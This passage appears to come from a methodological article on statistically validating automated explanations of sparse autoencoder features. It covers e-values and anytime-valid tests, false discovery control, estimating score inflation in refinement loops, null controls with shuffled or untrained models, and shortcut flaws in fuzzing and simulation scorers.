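An e-value avoids this problem. It is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains it as the money a gambler holds after starting with 1 and betting against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler can't expect to make money, so a large balance is evidence against the hypothesis.

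Take the null hypothesis that the explanation's balanced accuracy is 80% or lower. A coin toss decides whether each new text is activating or inactive, so the chance of a correct answer equals the balanced accuracy. Let $B_t$ be 1 if answer $t$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong. After $n$ texts, the balance is

$$K_n=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda_t(B_t-0.8)\big),$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet. With $\lambda_t$ fixed at 0.625, a correct answer multiplies the balance by 1.125 and a wrong one halves it. At a true accuracy of 80%, the average multiplier is $0.8\times1.125+0.2\times0.5=1$, so the bet is fair. At any lower accuracy, the gambler loses on average.

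Suppose the scorer gets the third and fifteenth texts wrong and the others right.

| Texts so far | Correct | Wrong | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 18 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 30 | 28 | 2 | 6.8 |
| 39 | 37 | 2 | 19.5 |
| 40 | 38 | 2 | 22.0 |

For a 5% error rate, the researcher can reject the null hypothesis as soon as the balance reaches $1/0.05=20$, which happens here at text 40. Stopping then is safe because at most 5% of gamblers in a fair or unfavourable game can ever reach 20, however long they play and however often they check. This result is known as Ville's inequality. If many gamblers each stop on reaching 20, their average balance can't exceed 1, because they can't beat the game on average. If more than 5% of them reached 20, those gamblers alone would push the average above $0.05\times20=1$. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) emphasise in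 *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* that researchers may stop or continue for any reason.

If the true accuracy is 90%, the balance reaches 20 with this bet after about 83 texts on average, though some runs take much longer. A conventional test with a fixed sample of 83 would detect such an explanation about 80% of the time. The fixed bet works badly for smaller improvements. If the true accuracy is 84%, the null hypothesis is false, but the balance tends to shrink because the bet is too large.

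A better strategy uses earlier results to adjust the size of each bet, which is allowed as long as the bet is placed before the next result is seen. Asiaee builds intervals this way that remain valid under repeated checking. For one GPT-2 circuit, the method needed 102 tests to confirm that the circuit restored at least 90% of the model's behaviour, compared with 1,875 for a cruder method that also allowed repeated checking.

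A researcher who sets a maximum sample size in advance can also use a threshold slightly below 20, according to *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026). With that lower threshold, sampling past the maximum could raise the error rate above 5%.

### Many features at once

A 5% false-positive rate for each feature still lets many useless explanations pass in a large SAE. Out of 1,000 useless explanations, up to 50 could pass on average. Controlling the false discovery rate instead limits the expected share of useless explanations among those that pass.

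Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, give a simple procedure called e-BH. To limit the false share to $\alpha$ among $K$ features, rank the e-values from highest to lowest and find the largest $k$ for which

$$e_{(k)}\ge\frac{K}{k\alpha}.$$

We then accept the top $k$ claims. Each has an e-value of at least $K/(k\alpha)$, so each false claim among them adds $1/k$ to the false share, and $1/k$ is at most $\alpha/K$ times that claim's e-value. There are at most $K$ false claims, and each has an expected e-value of at most 1, so the expected false share is at most $\alpha$. The tests don't need to be independent, which is useful for SAE features because many respond to the same texts.

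*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) combines e-BH with repeated checking. For each candidate feature, the method compares the model's behaviour with and without the feature and bets against the hypothesis that the feature isn't needed for the task. On artificial data with known answers, it made no false discoveries in ten runs. On GPT-2 small, using the same "Mary and John" task as Mahale, it accepted 6 of 89 candidates at a 5% false-discovery limit.

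With 89 candidates, a feature accepted alone would need an e-value of at least 1,780, while six accepted together each need at least 297. These high thresholds may explain why so few features passed. In the invented accuracy test, an explanation with 90% accuracy would need about 157 texts on average to reach an e-value of 297, compared with 83 to reach 20.

Khera also tried knockoffs, a method that compares real features with artificial ones that have similar correlations, but it accepted none of the candidates. Five of Khera's six features already had published interpretations that fit the task. This is encouraging, but the test showed only that the features matter for the task. Testing the wording of those interpretations would require a separate null hypothesis, such as the one about 80% accuracy above.

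### A new wording needs a new test

All of these guarantees require a fixed claim. A researcher can keep adding texts to the test of "'stop' after a negated verb" for as long as they like, but if they change the explanation partway through, they can't keep the balance.

Suppose the researcher looks at the two errors in the first 20 texts and adds exceptions that correct both. Recalculating with 20 correct answers would raise the balance from 2.1 to 10.5. But those bets are no longer fair, because the researcher wrote the new explanation after seeing the results. The balance for the revised explanation must start again at 1, with new texts.

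Starting again isn't enough if the researcher can do it many times, since each new test has its own chance of a false pass. Asiaee suggests dividing the permitted error rate among the explanations. For 40 explanations and an overall error rate of 5%, each would need a balance of 800 instead of 20, which takes about 184 texts on average at 90% accuracy. If the number of revisions is unknown, the researcher can allow an error rate of 2.5% for the first explanation and halve it for each one after that. The required balance then starts at 40 and doubles each time, reaching 20,480 for the tenth explanation.

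It is usually more efficient to let the loop revise freely on selection texts and register only its final explanation. That explanation must then reach a balance of only 20 on new texts, however many drafts came before it. If it fails and the researcher returns to the loop, the next registered explanation counts as another attempt.

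## Measuring the inflation in a particular refinement loop

A score on fresh texts measures how good a winning explanation is. To find out how much of the loop's gain was luck, a team also needs fresh scores for the explanations that the winner replaced. It can score them on the same fresh texts, provided those texts were built in the same way as the selection set.

### First drafts and winners on the same new texts

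1. Choose the features at random and set aside final texts for each one before the loop starts.
2. Run the loop as usual, saving every draft with its selection score.
3. For each feature, freeze the first draft, the leading draft after each round and the winner.
4. Score all of these once on the final set, with the same scorer, prompt and settings as the loop used.

For each feature, let $S_{\text{sel}}$ be an explanation's selection score and $S_{\text{fin}}$ its final-set score. Then

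$$\begin{aligned}
\text{apparent gain } A &= S_{\text{sel}}(\text{winner}) - S_{\text{sel}}(\text{first draft}),\\
\text{gain on new texts } G &= S_{\text{fin}}(\text{winner}) - S_{\text{fin}}(\text{first draft}),\\
\text{inflation } I &= A - G.
\end{aligned}$$

$I$ is the winner's drop in score from the selection set to the final set, minus the first draft's drop. If the interpreter wrote the first draft without using the selection texts, that draft's drop averages zero, so the average of $I$ estimates score inflation as defined earlier. Subtracting the first draft's drop cancels any luck that all the drafts share, such as an unusually easy selection set. If the interpreter had already read the selection texts, the first draft's score is inflated too, and $I$ measures only the inflation that refinement added.

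The average must include features whose first draft won, for which $I$ is zero. First drafts that lose tend to have scored low by chance on the selection texts, so averaging over only the features whose first draft lost would exaggerate the inflation.

Here are invented results for 100 features and a five-round loop. They are simulation scores, so chance level is 0 rather than 0.5.

| Leading explanation after | Selection score | Final-set score | Inflation |
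|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Round 1 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Round 2 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| Round 3 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Round 4 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Round 5 (winner) | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.06 |

The apparent gain is 0.10, but the gain on new texts is 0.04, so the other 0.06 is inflation. On a plot by round, the two scores would start together and then separate. The selection curve alone looks like steady progress with diminishing returns, much like the published curve for *NeuronScope*, but the final-set curve shows that real progress ended after round 2.

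The team could reasonably stop refining explanations of future features after two rounds. But using the final set to pick the best-scoring round for each of these 100 features would make it another selection set.

If the scorer's answers vary between calls, some of the inflation may come from that chance variation rather than from texts that happened to suit the winning explanation. Scoring the winner again on the selection set separates the two sources. If its score fell from 0.60 to 0.58, about 0.02 of the inflation would come from chance variation in the scorer's answers.

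If the loop scored 40 drafts per feature, scoring six explanations on a final set of the same size adds 15% to the scoring work. Scoring only the first draft and the winner adds 5% but doesn't produce the curve.

### A confidence interval for the inflation

The simplest interval uses the 100 values of $I$, one per feature. Suppose their SD is 0.15. The standard error of the average is then $0.15/\sqrt{100}=0.015$, and the 95% interval is

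$$0.06 \pm 1.98\times0.015 \approx 0.03 \text{ to } 0.09.$$

If the gains on new texts have an SD of 0.12, the interval for their mean is about 0.016 to 0.064. In this example, refinement helped, but the selection score overstated how much.

Using per-feature differences matters because some features are much easier to explain than others. If scores vary across features with an SD of 0.25, treating the four averages as unrelated would give a margin of about 0.10 instead of 0.03. An interval that includes zero doesn't show that a loop is free of inflation. Estimating the inflation to within 0.01 would take about 860 features at this level of variation in the differences.

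Resampling gives a similar interval without assuming a normal distribution. A program draws 100 features from the original 100 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and averages their values of $I$. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. If the features come from several SAEs, the program can draw SAEs first and then features within them, as *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* does in one of its comparisons.

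Resampling features doesn't capture the error that comes from the choice of documents. If all 100 features share the same documents, a few odd documents could shift many scores at once, and they would remain in every resample of features. The program therefore also resamples whole documents, separately for the selection and final sets, and recalculates every score from the saved predictions, without new calls to the scorer.

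Suppose this gives a standard error of 0.010. Combining it with the 0.015 from features gives $\sqrt{0.015^2+0.010^2}\approx0.018$, which widens the interval to about 0.025 to 0.095. The combined standard error is slightly too large, because both kinds of resampling pick up some of the same noise.

Neither method accounts for randomness in the loop, which would write different drafts if it ran again. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured this kind of instability for circuits in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026). They resampled the data 100 times, repeated the whole search each time and found that small changes in the data could produce very different circuits. They recommend routinely reporting such stability checks.

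Repeating an explanation loop 100 times would be expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that explaining 100 neurons with MAIA, an agent that runs its own experiments, cost about $65 for one image model and $116 for another. At those prices, 100 repeats would cost $6,500 to $11,600. One or two repeats are affordable and would at least show whether the estimate of 0.06 is typical of the loop.

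### Running the loop on null features

A final set measures inflation directly, but it can't reveal a fault that affects both sets or show whether a good score is hard to achieve. Null controls help with both problems. In a null control, the team runs the entire loop, including the search, on features that lack something the real ones are supposed to have.

| Control | What it removes | What an explanation can still predict | What a good final score means |
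|---|---|---|---|
| Activations shuffled across texts | The link between a text and its activations | Nothing about the text's content | A leak or a flaw in the test |
| Random directions in the trained model | The SAE's choice of direction | Whatever the model represents along that direction | Arbitrary directions can be explained too |
| Features of an untrained model | Everything the model learned | Mainly which tokens the text contains | The score doesn't require learned features |

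A program shuffles activations by swapping whole activation records between texts of equal length, separately within each set of texts. The "stop" feature might then appear active in a text about eggs. Any pattern the interpreter finds is a coincidence, so the winning explanation's selection score shows how high the loop can score by luck alone, and its final-set score should be at chance.

The loop itself has to run on the shuffled data, because a finished explanation would score at chance on shuffled activations no matter how much luck had raised its original score. A loop that writes its own test texts, like SAGE or DAFI, needs an extra step, because the model would return real activations for those texts. A small program can instead return a randomly chosen record for each text, and return the same record if the agent tests that text again.

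Shuffling texts leaves some patterns in place. A feature that is always active on the first token will still be active there after whole records change places, so the explanation "the first token of the text" will still be correct. A team that sees this can shuffle positions as well.

Subtracting the inflation on shuffled features from the gain on real ones would be a mistake. All explanations of a shuffled feature are equally bad, and an interpreter with nothing to find may try wildly different ideas, so shuffled features will usually show more inflation than real ones.

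### Dead salmons and untrained models

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They then ran a standard analysis that tested a great many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and it found some that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, since many of its methods give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Correcting for the number of tests removes the simplest cases. In the harder ones, the result is far better than chance but no better than the result from a random network. The paper therefore recommends that researchers treat explanations as statistical estimates, report their uncertainty and compare them with results from randomised networks as well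 as with guessing.

The comparison uses a simple test. The researcher runs the complete method on the real network to get a score $T$, then on $B$ randomised networks to get $T_1,\dots,T_B$. The p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of }T_b\text{ that are at least }T}{B+1}.$$

Suppose the winning explanations for a trained model average 0.54 on the final set, and we run the loop on 20 randomised models. If three of them reach 0.54, then $p=4/21=0.19$. If none do, $p=1/21=0.048$, the lowest possible value with 20 runs.

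The paper applies the test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT told positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. When the task was identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat the randomised copies. The other layers may still contain this information, because much of it is already in the vectors that represent the input tokens and survives a pass through random layers. Comparing against randomised copies shows how much of a probe's success does not depend on training in the later layers.

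The paper says that these controls need not take much compute, which is fair for probes. For a refinement loop, each control requires running the whole search again. An untrained model also needs its own SAE, which can take around 12 hours to train on a high-end GPU. Training twenty SAEs at that rate would take about 240 hours, so most teams will probably settle for one or two untrained models and describe the comparison without a p-value.

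*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) made this comparison for single-pass explanations. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on ordinary Pythia models and on versions with random weights, explained 100 features from each SAE and scored the explanations mainly by fuzzing. For the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores differed more for small models, which fits an earlier finding that such scores could distinguish trained from random one-layer models.

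These high scores on random models needn't be inflated. A random network still gives "stop" a different internal state from "egg", so an SAE can find a feature active on "stop", and an explanation that mentions "stop" will be right. When Heap and colleagues replaced each token's vector with fresh random numbers every time the token appeared, scores fell almost to chance. A team that used only this last control would conclude that its scores reflect something real, whereas with only random weights it might conclude that they mean nothing. Both results are compatible with explanations that accurately describe simple features.

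The features did differ in a way the scores didn't reflect. In random models, a feature's activation was usually concentrated on one or a few tokens. In trained models, it was spread over more tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. Since abstract features are probably harder to describe, the trained model's features may be more interesting despite the equal scores. Heap and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

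### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They report an interpretability score of 0.87 for their random baselines and 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. The score is the accuracy of a detection test with 50 activating and 50 random non-activating texts, averaged over 200 features.

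This near-match is less damning than it sounds. In the detailed results for one type of SAE, the score of 0.88 against 0.90 comes from a version in which each feature's decoder direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction. The encoder, which determines when a feature is active, had no such constraint. A detection test depends only on when the feature is active, so a nearly random decoder should not lower the score.

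The version with a random, frozen encoder is much closer to the random-direction control, since training could change only each feature's threshold and decoder. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. This suggests the score depends a good deal on features learning when to be active, although some random directions can be explained quite well.

Korznikov and colleagues ran the interpretability test only once per SAE, so the small differences in score should be read with caution. If scores vary across features with an SD of 0.12, the difference between two averages of 200 features has a margin of error of about 0.024, so a gap of 0.02 could be chance. Using random non-activating texts also made the test easy.

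For a fair comparison, a team using its own random directions needs to set each direction's threshold so that it is active as often as the real feature it replaces. Otherwise, one group might score higher only because its members are active more often.

### Features with known answers

The team writes the rule for an artificial feature, so it can check the winning explanation against that rule. For text, a program might return 7 for "stop" after a negated verb and 0 otherwise. For images, a program that detects a named object can serve as the neuron, with its confidence score as the activation.

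Artificial features also show what score a correct explanation should get. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) simulates a neuron for a concept present in 0.2% of inputs. The neuron's activation averages 1 when the concept is present (SD 0.2) and 0 when it is absent (SD 0.5). Even perfect predictions of where the concept appears have a correlation of only about 0.09 with the activation, although the neuron responds more strongly to a random input with the concept than to one without it about 97% of the time. A loop that raised the correlation well above 0.09 on a small selection set would almost certainly be fitting noise.

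*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of over 2,000 functions with known answers. Some work on numbers or strings, while others use a language model to imitate a neuron that responds to a topic or a component that recalls facts. For example, a function might return a country's capital, except for countries in South America. An agent chooses inputs, observes the outputs and writes a description of the function.

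When a description includes code, the researchers run it and compare its output with the true function's. For descriptions in words, another model sees three examples and picks the one that fits the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. If a function has an exception, the test includes cases where it applies, so a description that misses it loses points.

The best agent in 2023, based on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, often finding the general pattern but missing local details. Current models are far stronger, but the agent's results on string functions are still instructive. Its descriptions passed the three-example test 82% of the time, while its code reproduced the functions only 23% of the time. Much of this gap arose because the three-example test was easy to pass.

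Running a refinement loop on such functions could reveal false additions as well as missed details. For example, if a function's rule has no exceptions but the winning explanation excludes recipes, the loop has invented an exception. Counting the false clauses in each round would show directly whether the loop is accumulating the small chance gains described earlier.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* tests scoring methods on 80 artificial features whose correct explanations are known. Each feature responds strongly to one kind of text, moderately to a second and not at all to a third. The researchers wrote a correct explanation of each feature and another that swapped the strong and moderate cases, then checked whether each scoring method gave the correct one a higher score.

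| Scoring method | Features for which the correct explanation scored higher |
|---|---|
| Rank three texts by predicted activation | 80 of 80 |
| Predict activation in discrete steps | 67 of 80 |
| Binary tests, including detection and an adaptation of fuzzing | At most 22 of 80 |

Two of the binary tests, including the fuzzing adaptation, preferred the reversed explanation more often than the correct one, judging from the published averages, which count each tie as half. One would expect many ties, since the binary tests treat strong and moderate activation alike. The comparison shows that a loop guided by detection might never correct this kind of mistake. It doesn't show that ranking is better in general, because the researchers designed it around a distinction that binary tests ignore and their own ranking method captures. The mistake also needn't produce any inflation, since both explanations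 could do equally well on new texts too.

### Reading the results together

| Result | Most likely meaning | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores rise by the same amount | Little or no inflation | Whether known-answer features get correct explanations |
| The selection score rises and the final score falls | Refinement makes the explanations worse | The round at which the final score peaks |
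| The selection score is high and the final score is at chance | Nearly all luck, or a faulty final set | The selection scores of shuffled features |
| Shuffled features score well on both sets | A leak or a cue in the test | Shared documents, file access and rules that ignore the explanation |
| Untrained-model features score as well as trained ones | Accurate explanations of simple features may be enough for this score | How many different tokens each feature responds to |
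| Known-answer features score well with wrong explanations | The scorer misses the error | A test that separates the right rule from the wrong one |

Suppose the winners average 0.60 on the selection set and 0.02 on the final set. If shuffled features also reach about 0.60 on the selection set, luck alone is enough to explain the drop. If they reach only 0.15, luck is unlikely to explain it, and the team should look for a mistake, such as activations matched to the wrong final texts. The team can check quickly by scoring the correct explanation of a known-answer feature on the same final set. If that explanation also scores at chance, the test is faulty.

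When a null feature scores well on both sets, the interpretation depends on what the null removed. For a shuffled feature, the only legitimate reason for a high score is something the shuffle left intact, such as position in the text. For a random direction or an untrained model, the explanation may be correct. Suppose trained features average 0.54 on the final set and features from an untrained model average 0.50. The explanations of the trained features predict new activations as well as their final scores indicate, but those scores are weak evidence that the features reflect anything the model learned.

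The final score can also be higher than the selection score, which gives a negative estimate of inflation. With few features, this will sometimes happen by chance even in a loop that inflates its scores. The team should report the negative value with its interval. If many teams rounded such results up to zero, the average of their estimates would be too high.

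## What a good score on fresh texts still cannot show

Splitting the data works against luck because a lucky match with one set of texts is unlikely to recur in another. A flaw in the way a program builds its tests does recur, because the same program builds the selection set and the final set. In the earlier formula $S_i = q_i + c + d_i$, the term $q_i$ was the average score explanation $i$ would get on new texts of the same kind. That average has two parts,

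$$q_i = t_i + b_i,$$

where $t_i$ is the score the explanation would get on a test without the flaw and $b_i$ is what it gains from the flaw. Fresh texts get rid of $d_i$ but leave $b_i$ in place.

A loop that keeps the highest-scoring draft selects for all three terms. Suppose that $t_i$, $b_i$ and $d_i$ vary independently and normally among 40 drafts, each with an SD of 0.02. The winner should beat the average draft by about 0.075, with a third of the gain coming from each term. On fresh texts, the gain falls to 0.050, half of which comes from the flaw. A larger selection set reduces luck but increases the winner's gain from the flaw. If luck were eliminated, that gain would rise from 0.025 to 0.031, because noise would no longer obscure which drafts benefit from the flaw.

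### A fuzzing test that counting can pass

The clearest example of such a flaw is the surplus of marks in Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests, which Chen audited in December 2026. A typical test for GPT-2 small has 20 activating excerpts and five non-activating ones. In an activating excerpt, the program marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the excerpt's highest. A non-activating excerpt has no activations, so the program marks random tokens. The number it marks is the average number of active tokens in the activating excerpts, rounded up.

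Suppose the "stop" feature has activations of 7, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 on four tokens of an excerpt. Only the first is above the cut-off of 2.1, so the program marks one token but counts all four as active. If the other activating excerpts are similar, each will have one mark, and each non-activating excerpt will have four.

Under Chen's counting rule, the answer is no when an excerpt has the number of marks used for non-activating excerpts, and yes otherwise. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them by running a version of the original code. That version reproduced the stored order of the excerpts in all 2,030 runs. The order depends on the number of marks, so the rebuilt counts are probably right.

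The rule has an unfair advantage because someone has to supply the number to look for. Chen therefore found two rules that don't need that number, froze them, and registered a test on 500 new features.

| Method | Balanced accuracy, first 500 features | Balanced accuracy, 500 held-out features |
|---|---|---|
| Counting rule, told the number | 0.969 | 0.959 |
| Yes if the excerpt has fewer marks than the run's largest number | 0.905 | 0.902 |
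| Yes if the marks form one unbroken span | 0.924 | 0.913 |
| Stored language-model scorers | 0.838 | 0.844 |

On 27 runs for a Gemma model, the counting rule again did much better than the scorers (0.981 against 0.794), but neither of the other two clearly beat them. The current version of Delphi also has the flaw found in Neuronpedia's older code. By default, it marks the 25th of 32 tokens in every non-activating excerpt, but in only about 4% of activating ones.

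The language models don't seem to have relied on the surplus marks. Chen gave each non-activating excerpt the marks of an activating one, which reduced the counting rule to chance. Llama-3.1-70B, one of the original scorers, had a balanced accuracy of 0.861 on the original excerpts, and its accuracy changed by only 0.001 on the altered ones. So this scorer's accuracy came from something other than the marks, though the original score couldn't have shown that.

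A refinement loop could lead a scorer to use the marks by writing the shortcut into the explanation. If a draft said "a single marked word or phrase", a scorer that took this literally would apply the unbroken-span rule and score about 0.91 on a typical GPT-2 feature, regardless of what the feature responds to. Fresh excerpts from the same program would produce a similar score. No one has reported a loop doing this, but an agent that rewords an explanation 45 times, as the SPAR agent did, has many chances to arrive at such wording.

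### Comparing a score with rules that ignore the explanation

Simulation tests can have a similar flaw. Neuronpedia cuts its 17-token GPT-2 excerpts around the strongest activation, so 91.3% of activating excerpts peak on the middle token. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest gives an average correlation of 0.732. Given the explanations, Jev averages 0.478 on a subset of 49 features.

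Chen built a cleaner test for those 49 features, using 64-token windows cut at random positions from web text. Always choosing the middle token now gave a correlation of only 0.003. Jev averaged 0.331 with the correct explanations and 0.013 with explanations shuffled between features, so it must have been using the content of the explanations. An open model with 8 billion parameters also passed this check, scoring 0.194 with the correct explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

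Jev's drop from 0.478 to 0.331 can't be attributed to the position cue alone, because the new windows were also longer and contained a different mix of texts. When Chen varied length and position separately, shorter windows raised the score by 0.084, while centring lowered it by 0.006.

Chen proposes a rule for deciding when a score is evidence about an explanation. Let $f$ be the scorer, $e$ the explanation, $\tilde e$ a shuffled explanation and $\mathcal G$ a set of explanation-free rules chosen in advance. On the same test items, we need

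$$\text{score}(f;e) > \max_{g\in\mathcal G}\text{score}(g) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{score}(f;\tilde e)\le\max_{g\in\mathcal G}\text{score}(g).$$

A fuzzing score of 0.94 fails this test if the counting rule gets 0.97. The explanation may still be good, as the Llama result suggests, but the fuzzing test needs rebuilding before its score can count as evidence. If the same explanation still gets 0.94 after the marks are matched and the counting rule drops to 0.50, it easily meets the first condition.

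For a refined explanation, $\tilde e$ should be another feature's winning explanation from the same loop. An explanation like "A single marked word or phrase" would score about as well on the wrong feature as on the right one, which would show that it isn't specific to its feature. This check can catch shortcuts that nobody thought to include in $\mathcal G$. Training a small model on the test data without explanations can also catch them. Chen's model, trained this way, reached a correlation of 0.438 on new features, 83% of what the same model achieved when trained with explanations.

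None of this shows that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong. Jev's scores for the 49 features had a rank correlation of 0.73 between the original excerpts and the new windows, and Chen's registered test found no harm to the ranking. That test may not be very sensitive, though. When Chen deliberately planted a position cue in half of the features, the test never reported harm in 200 tries. The planted cue raised the scores but barely changed their order, so we still don't know whether the test would detect a real reordering. It also compared features with ordinary explanations, whereas a loop has to rank many similar drafts for one feature. (Chen's separate test of whether the best explanation changes was inconclusive, as described earlier.)

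### Simulators that don't need the explanation

A scorer can also do well by knowing the subject. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict a text classifier's answers, such as whether it would label a biography as that of a dentist, a physician or a surgeon. Explanations of the classifier were supposed to help the models make these predictions.

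The classifier had mislabeled half of the test texts, so a model that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. But models given only the task description and class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To do that, they had to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, perhaps because the same texts mislead both. Explanations raised the scores only slightly. For one group of professions, an explanation that listed "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against "dentist" led to the same average score (0.712) as one that listed "Dentistry" and "teeth" as evidence for it.

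Hiding the class names created a different shortcut. The explanations from the highest-scoring method revealed only what the hidden names meant, such as "Class_0" meaning "surgeon", and contained no information about how the classifier worked.

General knowledge helps much less with neuron explanations than it does in this setting. A biography that mentions teeth suggests "dentist", but it doesn't indicate which of a model's thousands of features the scorer should predict. Shuffled explanations reduce Jev's correlation almost to zero. The study also used simulators with at most 15 billion parameters and no extended reasoning, so its results may not apply to stronger models. Poché and colleagues found clearer benefits from explanations on a harder task, telling apart similar emotions such as anger and annoyance.

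### Changing the scorer

Scoring with a different language model can reveal gains that depend on how the first scorer interprets explanations. For example, given the explanation "'stop' after 'don't'", one model might also count "can't stop" as a match, while another might count only "don't stop". If a loop keeps the narrow wording because the first model interprets it broadly, the explanation's score should fall with the second.

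The new scorer also needs new texts. These invented figures show how much a winning explanation gains over the first draft under each combination of scorer and texts.

| | Texts used by the loop | New texts |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer used by the loop | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Different scorer | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Testing on new texts removes 0.04 of score inflation, and using a different scorer removes another 0.03 that depended on the original scorer. A team that changed only the scorer would report a gain of 0.07, more than twice the 0.03 that remains after both changes.

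A second judge given the same evidence doesn't test for score inflation. If the loop added "or waiting at traffic lights" to fit one odd text, any competent judge will find that the clause fits that text. DAFI's second judge had this limitation, so it could remove only the part of the luck that came from the first judge's inconsistent answers.

Changing the scorer can expose a habit only if the new scorer doesn't share it. In the stored fuzzing runs, Chen found that Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted activating excerpts 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked. For Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was only 4 points and could have been chance. Gemini's drop probably isn't just because off-centre excerpts are harder to judge, since Llama should then have had more trouble with them too. Switching from Gemini to Llama could therefore reveal an explanation that benefits from Gemini's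 preference for a marked middle token.

By contrast, three of the four simulators that Poché and colleagues tested agreed on about 85% of their predictions, and explanations made little difference to any of the three. Switching among those three would probably not have revealed the shortcut.

A gain can also disappear under a replacement scorer even when the revision is a real improvement. A weaker scorer may fail to apply a correct qualification and so score the first draft just as highly. The replacement should be at least as capable as the original, and the team should compare gains rather than raw scores, since some models give every explanation a lower score.

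The team can also have another model reword the first draft and the winning explanation without changing their meaning, then check whether the gain remains. Fuzzing requires several paraphrases, because van der Ben and colleagues found that rewording alone changed fuzzing scores a great deal.

### High scores with little causal effect

Predicting when a feature is active doesn't show what the feature does. In 2023, Huang and colleagues showed that the gap between the two could be large for OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons, even those with simulation scores of at least 0.8.

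The test was part of the problem, because OpenAI calculated each score on ten texts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. Five random texts will rarely reveal that an explanation is too broad, so a fresh set of ten would probably miss the error too.

The researchers tested causal claims with interchange interventions. They gave the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is", but replaced the activation of the neuron being tested with its value from "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should output 2001. The researchers ran similar tests for numbers, verbs, times and places, usually changing many neurons at once because a single neuron may have too little influence.

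One experiment compared three ways of choosing neurons for each concept: at random, by the scores of OpenAI's explanations, and by how well the neurons' activations tracked the concept in the test inputs. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much causal effect as random ones. The explanations did better than random on numbers, but still far worse than choosing by activation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked a concept could account for 80% of the causal effect.

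So neurons that responded to a concept often did matter, at least in groups. The explanations seem to have failed partly because they misidentified what the neurons responded to, and not only because the model didn't use what the neurons represented. GPT-4 wrote these explanations of single neurons in 2023, and today's explanations of SAE features may do better. The warning about the score still applies, because the researchers deliberately chose explanations that scored well.

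### Features that supposedly represent reasoning

A more recent study tested claims about SAE features. Researchers often look for "reasoning features" by comparing activations on worked solutions with activations on ordinary text. But worked solutions contain many words like "wait" and "let's", so a feature that responds to these words will pass as a reasoning feature.

SAE training may favour such features. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, analyse a simplified case in which reasoning leaves one consistent cue in the model's internal state, along with variation of total size $b$ spread over $m$ other directions, with an SD of $b/\sqrt{m}$ in each. A sparsity penalty of strength $\lambda$ sets any value below $\lambda/2$ to zero and shrinks the rest by $\lambda/2$. With $b=1$, $m=100$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the SD is 0.1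 and the cut-off is 0.25, so less than 1.5% of the variation's squared size survives, whereas a consistent cue of size 1 would shrink only to 0.75.

For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the researchers then took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text. They inserted a few of each feature's most activating words into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features became noticeably more active, counting small effects. In the 14 combinations covered by the main results, 23 to 66 of the 100 features showed a large effect, a rise of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

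For each feature that passed, Gemini 3 Pro proposed what the feature might be responding to and tried to show that it wasn't responding to reasoning. It wrote text without reasoning that might activate the feature, and reworded real reasoning so that the feature might stay inactive. Text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if the activation exceeded half the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning samples, and reworded reasoning counted if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. One successful counterexample was a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that began with "Okay, the biggest issue". None of the 248 features tested this way met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

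This is good evidence that none of these features is active on reasoning and only on reasoning. It is weaker evidence of how often they are wrong, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find failures for each feature. The definition is "intentionally strict". The result would be more informative if the same procedure had passed a feature known to track reasoning. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, reasoning could still be spread across many features.

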